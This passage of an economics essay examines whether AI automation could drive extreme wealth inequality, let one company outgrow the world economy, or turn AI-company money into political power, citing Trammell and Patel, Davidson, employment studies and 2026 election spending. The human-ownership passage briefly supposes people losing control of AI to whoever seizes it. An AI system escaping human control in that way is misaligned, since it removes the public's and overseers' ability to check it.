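With σ at 0.5, owners have ten times as many machines but earn a fifth as much from them in total. In practice they would stop building long before that, unless better technology gave workers a use for the extra machines. Most evidence suggests that σ is below 1 in the real economy. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

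Wages rise in every row of the table, so a falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. Wages fall when new technology moves work from people to machines, which the formula represents as a larger a. If σ is 2, increasing capital per worker tenfold and raising a from one third to nine tenths would together increase output almost ninefold and cut the wage by 56%.

In the extreme case, the cost of having a machine do the same work limits what people can earn. If software translates a page for five cents and clients don't care whether a person did it, translators can't charge more than that. Today a translator can move to work that machines do badly. After full automation there would be no such work, though she might still live well if five cents bought far more than it does now.

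### Piketty's argument after full automation

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution or a shock such as a major war, inequality keeps growing from one generation to the next. Rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, so their fortunes outgrow everyone else's.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. His account requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to be above 1, because otherwise the savings of the rich drive down their own returns and push up other people's wages. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. But once robots and AI can do nearly everything, a new machine no longer needs a worker to operate it, and this check on its owner's gains disappears. They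 conclude that Piketty will probably be right about the future, and they favour a global tax on capital. Their reasoning does not depend on when full automation arrives, and they do not predict a date.

The starting point would be very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75.

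However, people own different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, mostly their own homes, and a modest house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Company shares would gain much more, and Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for share ownership is well over 0.9. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

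Unequal returns would widen the gap further. If two fortunes start equal and one grows 10% a year while the other grows 8%, the first will be 2.5 times as large after 50 years and a little over 6 times as large after a century. At ordinary rates of return, then, the gap widens slowly enough for several generations of voters to respond. The problem would be more urgent if automation also made returns much higher and the differences between them much larger.

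Returns are unequal partly because some of the fastest-growing companies do not sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel connect this to the growing value of secret technology, which large investors can inspect before investing but small ones cannot. They gave the example that an ordinary American retirement account could not buy into xAI, but xAI's owner, SpaceX, has since gone public, as has Anthropic. These listings only partly solve the problem, because the public could not buy Anthropic shares until the company was worth more than $1 trillion, and earlier investors kept the gains up to then.

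### The end of catch-up growth

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had many workers whom imported equipment and methods could make far more productive. If machines can run without workers, cheap labour stops attracting factories and this source of growth disappears. Trammell and Patel, who credit the point to the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country has at the start.

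Natural resources would help some countries. American firms already build data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa. Output could therefore rise in a country without AI companies or much capital of its own while most of the income went abroad. Its voters might keep full control of a government that has little to tax.

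### How far could the labour share fall?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income would rise if machines could more easily replace workers. But he objects to the inference that the share would approach 100%. He argues that this would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people, with no task left in which people have even a comparative advantage, or that capital keep growing faster than labour without limit.

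Capital stops growing when the return on a new machine no longer covers the machine's loss of value and what savers want for waiting to spend their money. Suppose σ is 2, as in the last row of the table, and machines earn 15% a year at first. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, capital grows until the return on machines falls to 8%. By then, capital per worker has grown about elevenfold, and capital's share of income stops rising at 62.5%. Employers would still need workers, who would receive the other 37.5% of a much larger total income.

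Albrecht thinks AI could make this hurdle much higher. A processor loses value when a better one appears, even if it still works, and he considers a loss of 30% a year plausible for the most advanced hardware. Investors would also need 3% a year to compensate them for waiting. For the labour share to approach zero, each new machine would therefore have to earn at least 33% a year, however many already existed. This part of his argument is less persuasive, because the progress that makes older chips obsolete also lets investors buy more computing for the same money, and he accepts that AI could make capital cheaper to build.

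The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has done so completely. That is a fair point about the endpoint. Albrecht is more concerned with the decades before it, when labour's share of income might be falling but workers would still have jobs, wages and some leverage. Those decades also matter more for whether governments can act in time.

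### Human work and property rights

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects people to create new kinds of work for one another. Diners might prefer a human waiter, and few people would pay to watch robots play tennis. If customers insist on a person, labour stays scarce in that trade no matter how good machines get.

Trammell and Patel answer that automation can be full enough for their argument even if people keep some jobs, provided customers accept machine-made alternatives and don't rapidly shift their spending towards the human versions as machine-made goods become plentiful. The size of the human economy would then depend on how the owners of capital use their income. Wages would remain a substantial part of the economy if owners spent a fifth of that income on human performers, teachers and cooks. But if they reinvested nearly all of it in more machines,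 as the richest would have to do to stay ahead in the spiral, very little would reach workers.

Thompson also objects on the question of ownership. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AI would have fantastic abilities and people would still control it under the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of AI, but if abundance did arrive, he would expect ideas about property to "shift considerably". Legislatures have often changed what people may own and what owners may do, so an economist cannot assume that a claim to half the world's machines would survive.

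Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises, but he disputes those premises. They assume that people remain the main owners of capital and can invest sensibly while AI outthinks them, that nobody redistributes much for a very long time, and that states respect private property however large the holdings become. He would expect voters to tax or confiscate the most extreme fortunes if they kept real control, but if they lost it, whoever had taken control would decide who owned what. On either view, the distribution of wealth depends at least as much on politics as on σ.

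He also denies that inequality is bad in itself, and would be happy to live in great comfort while someone else owned a galaxy. He gives more weight to the objection that enough wealth soon becomes power.

### When people remain the bottleneck

Whether workers keep their share of income may depend on a few tasks that still need people. If AI drafts all of a law firm's contracts but clients want a lawyer to check each one, the firm can handle only as many contracts as its lawyers can check. Faster drafting makes the lawyers' time more valuable, and once drafting costs almost nothing, nearly all of the fee pays for the checking.

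Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), build this into a model with two layers. Production needs physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and it needs thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Physical capital and thinking are complements, since a robot is useless without instructions and instructions are useless without a machine. Within the thinking layer, income divides by the same kind of rule as before:

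AI income ÷ human income = [(1 − b)/b] × (AI/H)^w

AI and H are the amounts of thinking that software and people supply, b is the weight on human thinking, and w has the same role as r. If AI is a tool that complements people, w is negative. At w = −1, a hundredfold increase in AI relative to H divides AI's income relative to people's by 100.

Growiec and colleagues apply the model to three stages of automation. While AI remains a tool, its share of income may rise at first but then falls towards zero, and labour keeps a stable share. If AI takes over some essential tasks completely, people move to the remaining ones, where they are scarce and well paid. AI's share may stay high for longer, but it still falls towards zero eventually. The labour share falls towards zero only when AI can do every essential task.

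AI software's share of income also falls towards zero in that last case, perhaps after a steep temporary rise. Software is easy to copy until it fills all the available hardware, so chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners receive nearly all income. This result assumes that owners earn roughly what their assets contribute to production. The model does not include monopoly power, and a company that controlled the only good AI system could charge more than the system contributes.

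### Inequality from more limited AI

AI could make wages more equal but wealth less equal. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a survey of 28,588 British employees to see whose work is exposed to AI. About 60% of workers near the top of the income range were in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% near the bottom. But the high earners owned the most wealth and kept more of it in assets such as company shares.

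Rockall and colleagues then put these patterns into a model of the British economy. When AI only replaced tasks, the Gini coefficient for wages fell by 1.73 points on a 100-point scale, because high earners lost pay and low earners gained from higher productivity. The Gini coefficient for wealth rose by 7.18 points as returns on capital increased. In a version where AI also made many high earners more productive, wage inequality fell by only 0.22 points, and wealth inequality rose about as much as before.

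The size of these effects depends on Rockall and colleagues' assumption that AI would raise the capital share between 2014 and 2048 by as much as it had risen between 1980 and 2014, when firms automated routine work. Their model also has no unemployment, and workers cannot change occupation. It therefore describes a fairly ordinary technology that widens gaps in wealth while nearly everyone still works.

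### What employment data show so far

Payroll records provide the closest thing to an early warning. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

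They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment rose about 6% between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap had been 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

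Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off those they had, and base pay barely changed. Employment fell where people use AI to replace tasks, but held steady or grew where they use it to assist their own work. That distinction relies on Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, however, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 relative to earlier summers. Using a large US government household survey, they also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, and found no significant rise relative to either group. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase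 either.

Both findings can be right. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop widens the gap in the payroll data but counts as employed in the survey. The survey is also much smaller than the payroll records, so it could miss a problem confined to young people in certain occupations.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point to remote work, which spread through many of the same occupations. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, a large increase (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Remote work alone predicted the same fall. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work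 remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming dates the decline in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Casey Nemecek summarises a study of unemployment insurance records from 2015 to 2024, which found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rose from early 2022, also before ChatGPT, and then levelled off in most states. Fortune reported in June that economists at Google blamed interest rates.

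The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains when they allow for remote work or leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have measured an effect of AI. Because the gap has grown since 2025, an AI contribution is more likely than it seemed from the early data, but remote work could still explain much of the gap. None of these studies can test what would happen if AI became able to do most jobs.

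### Who would own the machines?

The argument that extreme inequality would arise among people is stronger than the argument that AI companies would own most of the economy. The wealthiest 1% of American households number more than a million, and their money is spread over banks, oil companies, farmland and office blocks as well as technology. If capital's share of income rose to 61% and AI companies owned a tenth of all capital at average returns, they would receive about 6% of national income. That would be a huge sum for one industry, but the other owners of capital would receive about 55%.

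If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, its developers may profit less than they hope. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of things that work alongside it. Railways, for example, brought more wealth to people who could suddenly sell their goods in distant towns than to the railway companies. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, income also ends up with whoever owns the chips, robots and data centres. That would favour Google over laboratories that rent their computers.

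Owning shares in an AI company also doesn't always bring control over it. Anthropic's founders would keep their majority of the votes even if millions of pension savers bought the rest of the stock, so the savers would share in the profits without gaining the power to decide. A large class of wealthy shareholders would not necessarily restrain the companies either, because shareholders who disagreed about almost everything else might still join the companies in opposing higher taxes on capital.

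## Could one company become larger than the rest of the economy?

A company that produced more than everyone else combined would be very hard to control. Nvidia is far smaller, at about 1% of US GDP. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers whether advanced AI could let a country or company grow that large. The essay is mostly about countries and turns to companies at the end. Davidson calls it speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

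### How a lead in size could widen

Two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If one is twice as large as the other and both grow 3% a year, it will still be twice as large after a century. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country with AGI and capable robots could use its output to build more workers. Those workers would produce more output, some of which would pay for still more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

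Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that for thousands of years higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, families had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this feedback loop. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI systems that replaced people in production and research might restore the loop. He concluded that economic growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

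His 2025 essay represents accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. If k is 0.015, two economies that start at 2 units and 1 unit initially grow at 3% and 1.5% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
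|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 30 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 33 | 200 | 2.0 | 99% |

Both economies follow the same path, but the smaller one takes 33 years to reach the size at which the larger one started. A few months later, the larger economy's output becomes infinite. That is impossible, so a real economy would have to leave this path before then. The larger economy's final share would depend on how fast it was growing when it left the path. At today's 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If it keeps that 14-year lead until output doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

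### What could hold a leading country back

The example leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade with one another and grow faster as the larger bloc. Davidson therefore accepts that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. He thinks the US could pass that threshold, because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and if US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would reach about 70%. This is weak support, because Britain took four centuries and started from a very small share. The US and its allies together already produce about half of world output.

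No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chip factories rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to reinvent them. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would then keep its share of the total. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. This argument is weaker if the leader depends more on foreign suppliers than they depend on it.

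Davidson is much less sure how to answer the objection that technology diffuses, meaning that techniques spread through sale, copying, leaks or theft. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

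The leading country's own companies would speed up the copying, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad and AI is worth more when it can direct them. Davidson imagines American AI showing German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots building the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban very profitable exports, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks the government might impose a ban if a small group had seized power and wanted dominance, or if the US and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to hold back authoritarian countries.

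A bloc might also hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. But the second answer assumes the government still controls the companies inside its borders.

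He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He does not know whether any country would make that effort. If one did, it might make its lead permanent by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system first.

### Nine doublings

One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up, while a country contains many firms competing to make those sales. Davidson finds it "surprisingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the world, but still thinks it unlikely.

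The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all the world's capacity for thinking, but it would still need factories and machines to produce physical goods. Before rivals caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined.

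Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not overtake the rest of the world just by buying capital. He therefore supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build copies of themselves. Nine doublings would turn that into $512 trillion, so if the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world within nine months.

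However, he expected physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that pace, the company would need 8.6 years to pass $400 trillion, or just over nine if everyone else's capital grew by 3% a year. To pass $400 trillion within a four-month head start, roughly how far open-weight models now trail the best closed ones, its capital would have to double every two weeks. A two-year head start would require doubling every 12 weeks.

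In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively reached the one-year figure, assuming abundant AI labour but today's physical technology. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Binder (2026) got a similar result in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using US government records of what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculated that if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as it could, output would double about once a year, or in under two years with construction delays. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Binder commented on Davidson and Hadshar's essay before it was published.

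Binder's figure applies to an economy that is already automated. He expects production to take several years to double if it starts from today's factories. He also notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That would be a very large advantage over a rival that started at the same size, but the company in Davidson's example starts at 1/400 the size of the rest of the world.

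### A faster explosion, and a missing government

Davidson later revised his essay and now considers the scenario more plausible than he did at first, though he would still bet against it. He now thinks the calculation should start after a software intelligence explosion, which would not need many more chips. By then the company would have much more capable AI than the first AGI, and that AI might design machines that copy themselves faster.

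Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help. If AI made progress 100 times as fast in the leading country, human engineers elsewhere would still take months to work out how a new product was made, and it would be obsolete by then. Spies would also have few people to recruit once AI did the research. He thinks even a small country with a lead of some months might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it, and that a company might too.

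Davidson replied that followers would have powerful AI of their own or could rent it, so their copying would speed up too. A supplier such as ASML could also refuse a bad deal and wait a few months for a second AI company to catch up. Their disagreement is mainly about how long one company would be the only one with such AI, and how quickly machines could reproduce by then. There is no direct evidence on either, since neither the AI nor the machines exist.

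Both men mostly discuss what the economics would allow. Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries, and his company succeeds only if its own government does not stop it. He acknowledges that the government would have very strong national security reasons to act, since the company could convert its factories to making weapons. The company's land and machines would also be subject to some state's laws and taxes. People disagree about whether governments would use those powers against AI companies in time, and the economic calculation cannot settle that.

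### Why most economists expect no explosion

Economists mostly expect much slower growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists from October 2025 to February 2026. Their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. At 7%, an economy doubles in about ten years.

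Their reasons were that businesses took decades to get large productivity gains from electricity and computers, and that power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. Some economists also expected ageing populations and trade conflicts to offset part of the gain.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain how growth could stay slow even if AI became extremely good at many tasks. They treat tasks as "weak links", which means that more of one task cannot easily make up for too little of another. If AI performs tasks that account for a share s of GDP with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

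(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, rather than how easily machines can replace workers. Software is about 2% of GDP, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Assuming cognitive work is a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth if AI did all of that work.

They also simulated a future in which AI speeds up research as well as production. When automation continued at its historical pace, growth reached only 2.5% by 2075. When the whole economy improved as fast as the computer industry has, incomes became infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Their numbers are preliminary, and they estimated past rates of automation by asking ChatGPT.

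Daron Acemoglu's estimate is lower still. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Binder, apparently with Acemoglu in mind, objects that such estimates effectively assume AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities.

Binder also answers the weak-links argument by pointing out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti's one-off calculation does not allow for this, because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. But in their simulations, as Davidson argues, growth explodes if machines can do every essential task. The economists' case therefore depends heavily on some tasks staying hard to automate for a long time, or on businesses adopting AI slowly. Their survey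 answers about the rapid scenario suggest that many expect these delays even with extremely capable robots.

### How a much smaller company could become indispensable

A company could escape democratic checks long before it became larger than the rest of the economy. A government will hesitate to act against a company if it would lose something essential that it could not quickly replace. The government might depend on the company for revenue, defence or running its own administration.

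A company would have to be very large for the US government to depend on its taxes. Federal receipts were a record $5.4 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Infostart's *2 000 000 000 000 dollár* (2026). UA.News' *US budget deficit reaches nearly $2 trillion in fiscal 2026* (2026) puts individual income tax at more than $2.8 trillion and corporate tax at $381 billion. Corporate tax from all companies therefore supplied about 7% of receipts. To supply a tenth by itself, one company would need about $2.6 trillion of taxable profit at the 21% federal rate, more than eight times Nvidia's operating income at its latest pace. The profit needed would be lower if wages collapsed and Congress taxed AI companies more heavily to replace the lost income tax. It is also much lower for a small country.

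Even after recent growth, the combined annual run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI is less than half of what the US government collected in October 2026 alone. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), up from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. Axios reported $70 billion for OpenAI, which brings the total to $151 billion. The US government collected $369 billion that October, according to Cyprus Mail's *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026).

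If the two companies' combined run rate tripled every year, it would reach $453 billion in October 2027, $1.36 trillion in 2028 and $4.08 trillion in 2029. It would pass the government's current receipts early in 2030:

ln(5,400/151) / ln 3 ≈ 3.3 years

*Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives a lower estimate of $50 billion for OpenAI, which would delay this by only about seven weeks.

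This illustrates how quickly tripling adds up, but there are good reasons not to treat it as a forecast. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, while tripling would take its run rate to $729 billion by October 2028. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Customers would also have to spend $5.4 trillion a year with two companies, more than a sixth of current US GDP. If the combined run rate grew by 50% a year instead, it would take nearly nine years to reach $5.4 trillion. Even then, that sum would be revenue, not profit or tax that the government depended on.

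A government's dependence on a company for defence or administration has much less to do with the company's size. Suppose a company's AI calculates a country's pensions and a replacement would take two years to build. The contract might cost less than 1% of the national budget, but ministers could not dismiss the company without leaving pensioners unpaid. They might therefore hesitate to fine it for something unrelated. The government could reduce this dependence by hiring a second supplier or keeping a copy of the system that its own staff could run.

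The company Davidson imagines tries to make the government over-reliant on its services while it builds its physical capital. If it succeeded, it would be indispensable while still far smaller than the economy, and the government might be afraid to stop its growth.

The US government was not that dependent on Anthropic in early 2026, since competitors had similar models. After the company pressed for limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Small (2026) reports in *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months* that this cut off its sales to the government and some other firms. Officials would find it harder to do the same to a company whose AI was far better than any alternative or had become essential to their own departments.

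## How far can AI companies turn money into political influence?

The third step of the argument is that the owners of AI companies turn their wealth into political control. A company can pay for election campaigns or hire lobbyists. Donations and friendships can give its executives access to the people who make decisions. The company can also supply expertise that a government lacks, own media that voters rely on, or use AI to persuade people. The evidence is much stronger for some of these channels than for others.

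### Does US policy follow the rich?

The best-known attempt to answer this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

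Each group's preferences predicted policy when Gilens and Page looked at that group alone. They then put all three groups into one statistical model to estimate each group's effect while holding the other two constant.

| Whose preferences | Effect when considered alone | Effect when considered with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| High-income people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
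| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so 0.76 means that going from the lowest support to the highest raises the estimated chance of a change by 76 percentage points. The effect of middle-income people's support fell almost to zero. Several newspapers concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not say so.

Bashir (2015) objected that the model could not reliably separate the influence of the two income groups, because they mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. In his simulations, where middle-income people had a true effect of about 0.4, the model estimated their effect at roughly zero in more than a fifth of trials.

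*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, compares how often the rich and the middle-income group got their way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the questions. In the other 185 cases, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87 times. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. Changes that only the rich wanted happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle wanted. Bashir counted the same 185 cases, so the two replies aren't independent evidence.

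A nearly even record does not prove that the two groups have equal influence, because each would also win about half the time if the government ignored them both. The middle also had an advantage because it more often wanted to keep things as they were, and blocking a law in Washington is easier than passing one. But the record is hard to reconcile with a government that simply obeys the rich. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019), a study of 49 Senate votes, also concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

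None of these studies measures what a trillion-dollar company could do. The "rich" in the data had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Pollsters also tend to ask about prominent issues, while a company may care most about an export licence or one clause in a tax bill. The estimate for interest groups is a closer measure of corporate influence, and it hardly changed when Gilens and Page added the preferences of average and affluent citizens to the model.

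### What donations and lobbying buy

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who had all donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told about the donations. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that money helps people get meetings, but the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

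Market power may also lead to more lobbying. *Political Power and Market Power*, by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, combines records of US mergers from 1999 to 2017 with data on lobbying and campaign donations. Mergers were associated with large, lasting increases in lobbying, but the evidence of an increase in donations was weaker.

Companies may lobby more when a few large firms dominate their industry. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $100 million to an industry and a lobbying campaign for it costs $30 million. If five equal firms share the benefit, each gains $20 million, so none will pay for the campaign alone. If the five merge, the new firm gains $70 million after paying for the campaign. The AI industry already consists of a few large firms, so each keeps much of what it wins.

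But more lobbying does not guarantee success. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Congress and found that the side with more resources was only modestly more likely to win.

If political money reliably bought policy, companies would spend far more of it. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, examines this puzzle. American dairy producers gave about $1.3 million to campaigns in 2000 and received price supports worth at least $1 billion. If the donations had caused the supports, each dollar would have earned more than $700, and every industry would have rushed to give more. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the results, donations had no significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. The paper concludes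 that most people donate as a way of taking part in politics.

Their puzzle is less convincing today than it was in 2003. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling opened the way for super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Even a super PAC that spends little can influence politicians who fear it will pay for their opponents' advertising. Studies that compare donations with votes would miss most of this effect.

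### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two well-funded groups fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It said it would support candidates who favoured a single national framework for AI (Leading the Future, 2025). Its rival, Public First Action, supports more government oversight and raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

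Groups trying to influence AI regulation spent much less than they raised. By the end of October, those that wanted looser regulation had spent about $36 million on candidates, and those that wanted tighter oversight had spent about $25.6 million, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026). These totals exclude spending in the last days of the campaign and in state elections, the main focus of Meta's own political committees, to which the company had committed tens of millions of dollars.

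By 24 October, independent groups had spent $3.1 billion on congressional races, and the two AI camps accounted for about 2% of that. Groups linked to cryptocurrency spent $162 million. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia takes about two hours to earn as much as both AI camps spent. The companies may have judged that election spending buys little influence, or they may have only just started spending.

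Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, was the largest individual donor of the 2026 midterm cycle, at $446 million. His America PAC spent $172 million on the Republican side, according to Hindustan Times' *US midterms 2026* (2026). Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Musk has many political interests besides AI, but the result shows that even the largest donor can back the losing side.

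Money probably matters more in primaries, where few people vote and many candidates are little known. Leading the Future claimed several wins there. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that it spent a combined $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, who all won or reached a runoff. But a group can build an impressive record by backing favourites. Leading the Future supported the frontrunner for a Senate nomination in Oklahoma and Jay Obernolte, a California congressman who was already a leading Republican voice on AI. That money may have helped keep politicians in office who already shared the group's views.

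### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future spent more on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district than on any earlier race. It was trying to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who was the lead sponsor of an AI transparency law. He was the only candidate it had opposed by then.

Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts total spending by AI groups at more than $27 million, most of it supporting Bores.

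| Who spent | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through its affiliate Think Big | more than $8 million | defeat Bores |
| Groups that favour AI safety rules, partly funded by Anthropic | about $19 million | elect Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | at least $10 million | elect Micah Lasher |

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second with about 35%.

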